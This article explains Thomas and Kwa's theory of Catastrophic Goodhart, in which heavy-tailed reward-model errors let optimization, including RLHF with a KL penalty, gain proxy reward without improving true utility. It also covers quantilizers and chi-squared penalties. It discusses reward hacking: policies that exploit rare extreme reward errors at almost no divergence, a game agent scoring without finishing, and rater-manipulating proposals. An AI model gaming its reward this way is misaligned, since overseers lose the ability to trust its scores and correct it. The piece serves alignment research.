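# Catastrophic Goodhart: Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa on heavy-tailed reward errors

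## Goodhart's law and the question Thomas and Kwa asked

Catastrophic Goodhart is a failure of optimization in which a score rises without limit but the goal behind it ends up no better served than before optimization. In 2023, AI alignment researchers Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa argued that whether this happens depends heavily on how often the score is extremely wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso then proved that the KL penalty, a standard safeguard in training language models, does not rule out this failure when such errors are common enough.

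The name "Catastrophic Goodhart" comes from Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". Most people know the version from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The word "catastrophic" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing an old skill while learning a new one, and does not mean a global disaster.

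### Four ways for a measure to fail

Neither wording of the law explains why the collapse happens. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed four mechanisms in a post at the end of 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worked them out in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional Goodhart is the simplest variant. An imperfect measure contains some noise, so anyone who selects on the measure also selects for the noise. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who signs the tallest applicant will usually not get the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as the goal plus a normally distributed noise term. If goal and noise both average zero and have equal variance, an item that scores 4 has an expected true worth of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected worth of 3. High scores therefore overstate expected worth, and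 since no measure is exact, the effect is unavoidable. But it looks mild, because selecting harder still gets you more of what you wanted. This reassurance depends on the noise being normally distributed, and Thomas and Kwa's result comes from changing that assumption.

In extremal Goodhart, the relation between measure and goal changes in the extreme cases that optimization reaches. Among ordinary players, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. This kind of failure can happen because people learned too simple a rule from ordinary cases, as when someone fits a straight line to a short stretch of a curve and extends it far beyond. It can also happen when the rule was right where people learned it but the world works differently elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant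 give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so that measured wind is no longer a reliable guide to damage at the top of the scale.

Regressional Goodhart can happen even if the noise is independent of the goal. In extremal Goodhart, the two are related, and the bad errors are concentrated in the region where the optimizer ends up.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure without acting on the goal. For example, a teacher who edits the gradebook raises grades without helping students learn. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In an example from the Goodhart's law entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a university promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, so researchers split one paper into three.

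*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objected that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about. This is probably right as history, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves write that their categories do not match the original discussion. But Thomas and Kwa set out to study the regressional case, and their result is interesting partly because this case had looked like the harmless one.

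### The score, the goal and the error

Call what the designer wants the true utility, V. Nobody can measure it directly, so the designer optimizes a proxy reward, U. The error X is the difference between them:

U = V + X, where X = U − V.

An answer that deserves a 3 and scores a 5 has an error of 2. Since X is whatever is left over, the equation holds for any score. Thomas made this point in a May 2023 comment, saying that the split is a choice of notation, though one can doubt that it is the natural way to divide the score. Only claims about how V and X behave, such as how large X can get and whether it is independent of V, add assumptions. Thomas agreed that independence is a strong assumption.

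In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) ask, "How much should you optimize for a flawed measurement?" Thomas recounts that he first took Goodhart's law to mean that any imperfect proxy fails if you push it hard enough. He then met the objection that, with normal distributions, each extra unit of score brings a fixed amount of the goal, so the proxy is wasteful but not hopeless. He later found this too optimistic, because normal distributions make extreme values extraordinarily rare and many real quantities don't behave that way. According to a page on Arbital, an online reference work, nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for this kind of failure.

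Thomas and Kwa had in mind a plan to use an untrusted AI to produce alignment research. People sample many proposals from the AI and keep the ones that human raters score highly. Here V is the real quality of a proposal, U is the rating, and X is the rater's mistake. The plan is useful if judging proposals is much easier than writing them, and alignment researchers disagree about whether it is. John Wentworth takes one view, and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike take the other. Thomas and Kwa asked what the raters' mistakes would have to look like for the plan to work.

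### RLHF and the KL penalty

The same equation applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for making language models behave as people want. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text, called the base policy and written π₀. It gives some probability to every possible output. People judge samples of text, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Its prediction is the proxy reward U. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs with high U.

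The reward model always has some error, because the data are limited and human judges have biases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an older example of what a bad reward can do. An AI agent trained to earn points in a racing game got a high score without finishing the course.

To limit such damage, developers add a charge for moving away from the base policy. They measure the distance by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

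D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ).

For each output x, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times more likely x is under the new policy than under the base policy, then averages these logarithms over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the base policy gives answers A and B half the time each, and a new policy gives A 90 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Dropping B altogether raises it to only ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the new policy always gives an answer that the base policy gave one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats, and if it ever gives an answer that the base policy never gave, the divergence is infinite. The divergence can therefore rise much more when a policy adopts answers that the base policy rarely or never gave than when it drops answers that the base policy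 often gave.

The training objective is then to find the policy π that maximizes

E[U(π)] − β · D(π‖π₀).

The first term is the average proxy reward. The second is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the best policy gives A about 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99 percent of the time at β = 0.1. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen target.

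Penalizing divergence from the base policy should limit reward errors because a reward model is most reliable on text like the text it learned from, so a policy that stays close to the base policy stays where the errors are small. Kwa and colleagues describe this as the penalty's main purpose in RLHF, and they point to experiments by Leo Gao, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman in which true performance began to fall once the divergence grew too large. The reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that little can go wrong when the divergence is small. Because the divergence is an average, a policy could behave exactly like the base policy nearly all the time and do something very different on rare occasions. How much those occasions can distort the average reward depends on the tails of the error distribution.

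### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution is the probability F̄(x) that a value comes out above x. Every tail shrinks to nothing as x grows, and what matters here is how fast. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition, by which a distribution is heavy-tailed if

lim e^(sx) · F̄(x) = ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0.

The factor e^(sx) grows exponentially, and for small s it grows slowly. If the product still goes to infinity however small s is, then the tail falls more slowly than any exponential. All other distributions are light-tailed. Three familiar distributions show how far apart tails can be:

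| Distribution | Chance of a value above 10 | Chance of a value above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 3 in 10⁸⁹ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 940 | 1 in 7,300 |

The Student-t distribution looks like a normal bell curve with fatter ends. With three degrees of freedom, its standard deviation is about 1.7, which slightly inflates its chances in the table, but even when it is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a value above 10 is about 1 in 4,800. More importantly, raising the threshold from 10 to 20 divides the exponential's chance by about 22,000 but the Student-t's by only about 8.

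With s = 0.5, the product in the definition is 0.0067 for the exponential at x = 10 and 0.000045 at x = 20, and it keeps shrinking. For the Student-t it is 0.16 at 10 and 3.0 at 20, and it keeps growing. The exponential does pass the test for values of s above 1, but a heavy-tailed distribution must pass for every positive s, so the exponential counts as light-tailed. This borderline case matters because some of the theorems require an error whose tail is lighter than every exponential, as the normal's is.

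A language model with a limit on text length has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward has a maximum and cannot, strictly speaking, be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

Heavy tails are fairly common. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post from May 2024, lists financial returns, personal wealth and robot sensor errors as examples. It adds a case closer to AI training, in which agents exploit a flaw in a physics simulation and produce values thousands of times larger than normal. When the sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. So if U is huge, it matters a great deal whether V or X is more likely to be the cause.

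### From a forum post to a conference paper

Thomas and Kwa published *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* on 9 May 2023 and described it as something of a sequel to Eric Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results?* They published the proofs six days later in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. In this first version, they modeled optimization as keeping only the outcomes whose scores cleared a high threshold, and they assumed the error was independent of the true utility.

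The May 2024 post replaced the threshold with the RLHF objective. Its argument that optimization can fail also no longer assumed independence, which the post called the weakest part of the earlier work. The result that light-tailed errors allow unlimited gains still needs that assumption. Kwa seems to have done most of the work in this second stage, as the post appears in Kwa's list of writings but not in Thomas's, and Kwa alone signed the appendix with its proofs.

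The full paper came out in July 2024, and its authors presented it that December at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It combines both lines of theory and adds experiments on reward models. Kwa, the first author, credited Garriga-Alonso, of the research organisation FAR AI, with helping to write it and deal with the reviewers. The paper lists Thomas's affiliation as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but according to a footnote, he did the work while not at the company.

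By October 2024, after a period of independent alignment research, Thomas was working on Anthropic's pretraining team. None of his posts on the forum LessWrong since then, the latest from January 2026, is about Goodhart's law. Kwa has since worked at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and is now at OpenAI.

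## Selecting on a flawed score: why extreme errors decide the outcome

Thomas and Kwa's first model draws outcomes at random from the base policy and keeps those whose proxy reward U is at least a threshold t. Raising t means optimizing harder. They study how E[V | U ≥ t], the average true utility of the outcomes kept, changes as t grows. In the plan to get alignment research from an untrusted AI, selecting this way amounts to picking at random among the proposals that raters scored t or higher.

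### Where a high score comes from

A score of 20 can come from a V of 10 and an error X of 10, or from either one supplying all 20. Suppose V and X are independent and both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The even split then has a relative probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the lopsided one e⁻²⁰⁰, so nearly everything that scores 20 is close to an even split. This is because each further step from the mean of a normal distribution reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. Fewer than 1 percent of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are at least 5 above it.

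*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* contrasts this with a distribution whose density falls as e^(−√|x|). At a score of 20, the even split has a relative probability of about e^(−6.3) and the lopsided one e^(−4.5), so the lopsided outcome is about six times likelier. At a score of 200, it is about 350 times likelier. Each further increase in V or X reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the one before, so a huge score is most likely to come almost entirely from one of them. If V and X have identical tails, about half of the top scorers are excellent and the other half are flukes. But if X has a heavier tail than V, nearly all the top scorers are flukes once the threshold is high enough.

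### The two theorems

Kwa and colleagues state the bad case as Theorem 5. It has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that if X₁ and X₂ are two independent draws of the error, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, tᵖ · F̄_V(t) / F̄_X(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

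As t grows, E[V | X + V ≥ t] therefore approaches E[V]. In the limit, selecting on the score gives the same expected true utility as not selecting.

Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. The definition contains a 2 because when two errors add up to something enormous, it is because one of them was enormous, and it could have been either one. Log-normal distributions are subexponential, and so is any distribution whose tail decays like a power of x. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but they take some work to construct.

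The proof splits the possible values of V into four regions, using a cutoff h that grows slowly with t. If V is below −h, the error X has to exceed t + h to make up for it, and both are unlikely. If V is between −h and h, the tail of X is so flat around t that selection hardly changes the odds of one value of V over another. With a Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) and a threshold of 1,000, an error above 995 is only 3 percent likelier than one above 1,005, so an outcome with V = 5 has almost no advantage over one with V = −5. If V is between h and t − h, then V and X are both fairly large, which is rare because a huge sum usually comes from one huge term. If V is above t − h, it supplies nearly the whole score. Such outcomes have a V of about t, so the fourth condition requires them to be so rare that their probability multiplied by t adds nothing to the average. That leaves the region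 between −h and h, where V has the same distribution as before selection.

Theorem 6 gives conditions under which selecting for a high score works well. V and X are again independent, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound. The theorem also requires F̄_X(t + 1) / F̄_X(t) → 0, which means that the probability that an error above t also exceeds t + 1 goes to zero as t grows. This makes the tail of X lighter than every exponential. Then E[V | X + V > t] → ∞, whatever kind of tail V has. The result extends a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived for normal or bounded errors.

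This proof is much shorter. For any level c, it compares the survivors with V below c to those with V above c + 1. Everything in the low group needed an error of more than t − c, while t − c − 1 was enough for the high group. By assumption, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare relative to errors above t − c − 1 as t grows, so the low group's share of the survivors goes to zero. This holds for every c, so the average of V grows without bound.

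The two theorems don't cover every case directly. If the error is heavy-tailed but V's tail is heavier by the margin Theorem 5 requires, the theorem applies with V and X swapped, and all the selection pressure goes toward raising V. Exponential errors satisfy neither theorem, because each additional unit of error reduces the tail probability by the same factor.

### One goal, three kinds of error

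A calculation shows the difference in numbers. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error be independent of it. For this V there is a shortcut, which follows from integrating by parts:

E[V | U ≥ t] = f_U(t) / Pr(U ≥ t),

where f_U is the probability density of the score. Statisticians call the right-hand side the hazard rate. It measures how quickly the outcomes run out as the threshold rises past t. If they run out ever faster, V keeps growing, and if they run out ever more slowly, V falls back.

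| Threshold t | Normal error, variance 4 | Exponential error, rate 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With normal error, the expected V grows roughly as t/5, because V contributes one fifth of the score's variance. With exponential error, it levels off at 1. With Student-t error, it peaks at about 0.93 near t = 2.5, a threshold that keeps the top 7 percent of outcomes, and then falls toward 0 roughly as 3/t.

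At t = 3, the Student-t measure does better than the normal one, partly because its error has a smaller variance (3 rather than 4). Someone who compared the two measures under mild selection would therefore choose the one that fails under stronger selection.

The bottom row makes normal error look better than it is in practice, though. With Student-t error, about one outcome in 900,000 scores above 100. With normal error, about one in 10⁴³⁶ does, so the expected V of 20 is unattainable in practice. If you keep the top one in 900,000 under normal error instead, the expected V is about 2.2, compared with 4.9 under a perfect measure. The gains in Theorem 6 are unlimited, but they grow very slowly as selection becomes stricter.

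Kwa and colleagues checked the theory by simulating best-of-n, which draws n outcomes and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so that in ordinary cases the score mostly reflected the goal. They raised n from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials. With normal error, V kept rising as n increased. In five of the six combinations they tried with log-normal or Student-t errors, V began to fall once n reached around 100 or 1,000, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, V never got much above zero. Heavy-tailed error can therefore start to lower V at values of n that people could easily use.

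In the alignment-research plan, the raters' mistakes therefore must not be heavy-tailed if the quality of proposals is light-tailed, or much heavier-tailed than quality if quality is heavy-tailed. Nobody knows which kind of tail quality has, so *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends making the mistakes light-tailed to be safe.

Averaging many independent ratings, as one reader suggested, makes extreme errors rarer but doesn't change the limit. If you average 100 Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom), a given extreme error becomes about 10,000 times rarer, but the tail still falls as the inverse cube of the error's size. Taking the median would thin the tail. Both methods need independent ratings, and human raters tend to be fooled by the same things.

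### How much worse regressional Goodhart can be

Regressional Goodhart had seemed only to reduce the gains from optimizing. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, looks for a model in which optimizing a nearly correct objective does worse than not optimizing at all, and calls the task "surprisingly non-trivial". It notes that more optimization of a noisy measure still helps on average under a wide variety of assumptions. Theorem 5 shows that the gains can disappear entirely, even when the noise is independent of the goal.

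However, it can't exceed 100 percent. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that if V and X are independent, the average V of the survivors is never below the base level. For any fixed error x, selection keeps the outcomes with V ≥ t − x, and cutting off the bottom of a distribution cannot lower its average. Since this is true for every x, the average over all survivors can't fall below the base level either.

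El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang reached a similar result in *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment* (2024). They distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

One reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because V can't end up below the base level here. The reader argued that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and that a company like OpenAI could take the theorem as proof that optimization does no harm even in the worst case. Kwa replied that they had wanted to show that bad outcomes are possible even with independent errors, and that other researchers had already formalized the case where pursuing one goal damages another. Kwa added that extremal Goodhart is probably more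 important overall but wasn't what they were trying to model.

Kwa also questioned whether the starting point is harmless. If alignment training leaves a language model with no more true utility than its base policy had, the training has failed. And for a superintelligent system, the analogue of an unselected outcome might be the world in some random state, which would be a global catastrophe. I think the first point is right, but the second depends on what we take the base policy to be, which the theorem doesn't specify. The objection is fair if "catastrophic" has its ordinary meaning.

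Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives one formal account of outcomes worse than the base. In their model, people care about several features of the world, and a limited budget means that more of one feature leaves less for others. If the designer tells the optimizer about only some of the features, it takes resources from all the rest. One forum reader found this unsurprising because the model assumes away improvements that involve no tradeoff, such as sleeping in your bed rather than on the floor. That seems right to me, though the assumption becomes more reasonable once an optimizer has already made those improvements. The damage in this model comes from a conflict between the score and the goal, which can't arise when the errors are independent.

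### Is the error really independent of the goal?

Both theorems assume that V and X are independent, which is their weakest point. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* says that this assumption fails in real life. More complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to judge, so V and X would both vary more for them. In some cases the relationship might be reversed, such as when a very good plan comes with a formal proof that a computer can check.

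A reviewer on the forum extended the point with examples closer to extremal Goodhart. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of lifelike dolls. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but not one that contains "superhumanly clever manipulation and psychological warfare". The reviewer did not expect this kind of error to behave like random noise. Leo Gao similarly commented that catastrophic Goodhart seems much more likely to come from errors that depend on the goal than from independent, heavy-tailed errors.

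Thomas wrote in 2023, before this review, that similar results would probably hold under a much weaker assumption. The discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also contains a defense of independence as a toy model. Some properties of a plan raise its rating because they make it better, such as a solution to a real technical problem. Others raise the plan's rating without improving it, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone. If the two sets of properties vary separately, V and X are independent. The most extreme errors would come from something like tricking the rater into typing a huge number, which needn't affect the plan's quality much.

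I find this plausible for flattery and fancy words, but less so for the reviewer's example. A proposal that manipulates its readers is probably worse than a random one, because whatever wrote it was trying to manipulate them. V would then end up below the base level, and Theorem 5 would be too optimistic.

The good case can also depend on independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that it isn't enough for the error to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. In their example, V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The rater is therefore unbiased at every level of V and makes no errors on exceptionally good work.

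But selection now fails. To score above a high t, an outcome needs either a V above t, with no contribution from error, or a V between −1 and 1 and a large error. The second route is far more common because the error has twice the standard deviation of V. The paper gives the limit of expected V as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. Outcomes with V near 1 need slightly less error than others in the range from −1 to 1, and at high thresholds this small difference makes them far more common among those that pass. At t = 100, the expected V is about 0.96. Selection still fails with the corrected limit, because expected V stays bounded. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, expected V would grow without bound as t/5, so making the rater more accurate on the best work eliminates those gains. The success in Theorem 6 depended on raters overrating excellent proposals as often, and by as much,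 as mediocre ones.

When errors depend on quality, selecting for high scores can make outcomes worse, not just limit how much they improve. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes a rater who is unbiased at every level of quality but whose mistakes grow very fast as the work gets worse. To illustrate, suppose V has density e^(−|v|)/2 and the rater is exactly right whenever V is at least 0. When V is negative, the error is e^(|V|/2), upward or downward with equal probability. Without error, an outcome needs a V of at least 1,000 to score 1,000, which has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A terrible outcome with a V of −14 scores above 1,000 half the time. The average V among outcomes that score above 1,000 is about −15, and it keeps falling as the threshold rises.

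Without independence, the limit depends on what the outcomes with enormous errors are like. One of the theorem's authors made much the same point to a reader in 2024, and thought that an outcome whose utility people had overestimated by 10 trillion points did not sound especially good.

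## Why the KL penalty can fail, and what quantilizers limit instead

Selecting on a threshold is only a rough model of how developers train language models. RLHF uses a KL penalty instead. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this penalty as part of modern post-training, but *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, leaves it out. When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a large proxy reward from them while incurring almost no KL penalty.

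### A large reward for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that the distribution of any heavy-tailed quantity with a finite mean can be changed to raise the mean above any target, while keeping the KL divergence from the original below any positive limit, however small. One way is to raise the total probability of outcomes above a high level t to c/t, where c is a constant. All outcomes above t become more likely by the same factor, and all others become slightly less likely.

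Outcomes above t are worth at least t each, so giving them a probability of c/t raises the mean by at least about c. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / F̄(t) ),

which is the new probability of the tail times the logarithm of the density ratio there. In a heavy tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so after division by t the cost shrinks to nothing. In an exponential tail with mean 1, ln(1/F̄(t)) equals t, and the cost settles at about c nats. In a normal tail the cost is about ct/2 and keeps growing.

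Suppose the error X is always at least 1 under the base policy and exceeds t with probability t⁻³, and let c = 10.

- At t = 1,000, the base policy produces an error above t once in a billion outputs, and the new policy does so once in 100. Those errors average 1,500, so the mean rises by about 15. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats.
- At t = 1,000,000, the frequency goes from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000. The mean again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

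Even with β = 100, the penalty on the second policy would be 0.03. If the error were standard normal, no policy could raise the mean error by more than √(2·KL), which is about 0.55 for the first divergence and 0.02 for the second.

The gain stays at 15 only because c is fixed. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a Student-t distribution, giving its upper tail a probability of t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. The mean then grows without limit while the divergence goes to zero. In the example above, using t^(−0.8) at t = 10¹⁰ raises the mean by 150 with a divergence of 0.0000005 nats. The RLHF objective therefore has no maximum for any value of β.

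True utility doesn't share in these gains if it is light-tailed, which is the point of Theorem 2. One way to see why is a standard inequality that holds for every s > 0:

E_π[V] ≤ ( D(π‖π₀) + ln E_π₀[e^(sV)] ) / s.

For a light-tailed V, the average of e^(sV) is finite when s is small enough, so a small divergence allows only a small gain. For a standard normal V, the best choice of s gives the √(2·KL) limit used above. For a heavy-tailed V, that average is infinite for every s, and the inequality gives no limit. None of this depends on how V and X are related, so this failure needs no independence assumption. But the inequality limits only how much V can gain. If V has a heavy lower tail, applying the same construction to that tail makes the average V far worse than the base policy's, again with almost no KL divergence.

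Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each token is added to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. You can therefore make every text that scores above t more likely by the same factor, and the divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between the new and original distributions of scores. A policy that writes token by token can produce the new distribution exactly by sampling each token according to its conditional probability under that distribution, given the text so far. This step would fail in an environment with its own randomness, because a policy can't change the probabilities of the environment's random events.

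### Would training find such a policy, and would anyone notice?

The theorems show only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case V could grow too. The example gives another reason to doubt that training would find these policies. The base policy produces an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ tries, and training learns from outputs the policy produces, so it would have to reach such errors through a series of less extreme exploits.

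They are more worried about setups where developers hold the divergence near a fixed target. Theorem 2 then puts an upper limit on V, and they think V would probably end up near the base level. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how severe each exploit is. More severe exploits increase the divergence, so the AI has to reduce it elsewhere to stay near the target. Once the reward is large, making exploits rarer would lose a lot of reward, while lowering the quality of ordinary answers would lose little.

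The first published version said that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by watching its outputs. A reader objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn them, and that rewards large enough to change the policy would be easy to catch as outliers. The reader saw one exception, a model that works out the reward function and produces the exploit without having practised it. The reply accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but added a worry that future training methods might reinforce behavior internally, where people can't inspect the rewards.

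The reader seems right about present methods. Someone reading a thousand outputs of the second policy above would almost certainly see nothing odd, but the reward log would contain a score of a million when the average is 1.5. The log helps only if someone checks it and treats such a score as a fault rather than a success.

### Errors light enough for the penalty to work

When the RLHF objective has a maximum, the optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(U/β) and rescales. Because U = V + X, this factor is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, exp(X/β) has the same average at every level of V and cancels out. The distribution of V is then its base distribution reweighted by exp(V/β), whatever the error is. A smaller β favors high V more strongly, and by Theorem 4, if V has no upper bound, its average goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

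Most of the KL divergence still comes from raising the error, not V. If V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4, then at β = 0.5 the average V is 2 and the average error is 8. The divergence is 10 nats, of which 8 come from raising the error. If the measure had no error, the same 10 nats would raise the average V to about 4.5.

Theorem 4 as stated has a gap. It assumes only light tails, which include exponential ones, but the reweighting formula holds only if exp(U/β) has a finite average under the base policy. Hong and colleagues include this condition in their version of the standard result. If the error X is exponential with rate 1, the average of exp(X/β) becomes infinite once β falls to 1. For a standard normal V, the average V has risen only to 1 by then, and the objective has no maximum for smaller β. Exponential error set the same ceiling of 1 under threshold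 selection. β can go all the way to zero only if the tails are lighter than every exponential.

### Quantilizers cap the density ratio

In the heavy-tailed example, the first policy makes certain outputs 10⁷ times more likely than before, and the second makes some outputs 10¹³ times more likely. These increases add little to the KL divergence because the outputs are still rare. An obvious alternative is to limit the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one.

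Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already designed an agent that does this, which she called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it doesn't take the highest-scoring action but picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. Outputs in the top fraction become 1/q times likelier, and all others get probability zero. So for any cost C that is never negative,

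E_quantilizer[C] ≤ (1/q) · E_π₀[C].

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the base policy's. If one in a million of the base policy's outputs does serious harm, the chance that the quantilizer produces a harmful output is at most 1 in 10,000, even if every harmful output scores in the top 1 percent. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm is or accounts for it in the score.

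A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't produce either policy from the example, because their ratios are far above its limit of 100. But its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is about 30 times the first policy's and 16,000 times the second's. A KL limit loose enough to allow this quantilizer would also allow both bad policies.

*When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that, under a cap on the density ratio, quantilizing also gets the most proxy reward. Quantilizing does this by giving the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows until none is left. Taylor's design answers an old objection to agents that settle for "good enough", which is that building a ruthless maximizer is often a good enough plan. A quantilizer will rarely build one if the base policy almost never does.

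With q = 0.01, the guarantee only limits expected harm to 100 times that of the base distribution, which offers little protection if the base distribution's expected harm is already large. The guarantee also weakens quickly over repeated choices. Four independent decisions with the same q allow a combined probability ratio of 100⁴, or 10⁸. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, and stresses that a lot depends on the choice of base distribution.

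In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell raise a separate objection to KL limits, about the base distribution. In practice, the base policy is a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good Bayesian predictor is uncertain, so it assigns some probability to many behaviors that the person would never choose. An agent can then adopt one of those behaviors with only a modest KL penalty, particularly if the behavior is simple to describe. This problem doesn't depend on heavy tails, and a cap on the density ratio wouldn't obviously fix it, because the cap is also relative to the predictor rather than the person.

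A quantilizer doesn't ensure that V improves, either. Keeping only outputs with U ≥ t is quantilizing, with q equal to the base probability of scoring that high. So by Theorem 5, if the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the gain in V disappears as q shrinks. The safety of a quantilizer therefore comes from keeping q fairly large. In the earlier example with Student-t error, V was highest with q around 0.07.

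Best-of-n behaves much like a quantilizer. The chosen output's rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density n·u^(n−1), so the density ratio never exceeds n. Best-of-n can only return a harmful output if one appears among the n draws. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good.

### Limits between KL and a hard cap

A hard cap treats a ratio of 99 as acceptable and 101 as forbidden. The chi-squared divergence is a softer limit. It averages the density ratio itself, minus 1, over the new policy's outputs:

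χ² = E_π[ π/π₀ − 1 ].

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that U and V have a correlation r > 0 on the base policy's behavior. They prove that

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in U)/σ_U − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ],

where σ_V and σ_U are standard deviations under the base policy. The reason is that you can split U into a multiple of V and a remainder uncorrelated with V, and no policy can raise the average of the remainder by more than √χ² of its standard deviations. This works for heavy-tailed errors as long as their variance is finite. In the worked example √χ² is about 316 for the first policy and 10,000 for the second, while a gain of 15 is at most 17 standard deviations, so the penalty rejects both.

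The condition for a positive bound is also hard to meet. If the proxy is normally distributed and you keep the top 1 percent of outputs, the proxy gain is 2.7 standard deviations and √χ² is 9.9, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if r is above 0.96. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the worst-case guarantee weak and derive a sharper one, which subtracts the square of the standardized proxy gain from χ². But a little algebra shows that their bound becomes positive at the same value of r. To guarantee more under strong selection, you would need to know more about the error than its correlation.

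Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in RLHF, using a larger reward model to supply the gold reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered this to 9.16. Either penalty prevented this drop. With the best coefficient for each, KL reached 16.81 and chi-squared 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the gap of 0.13 is weak evidence that chi-squared is better.

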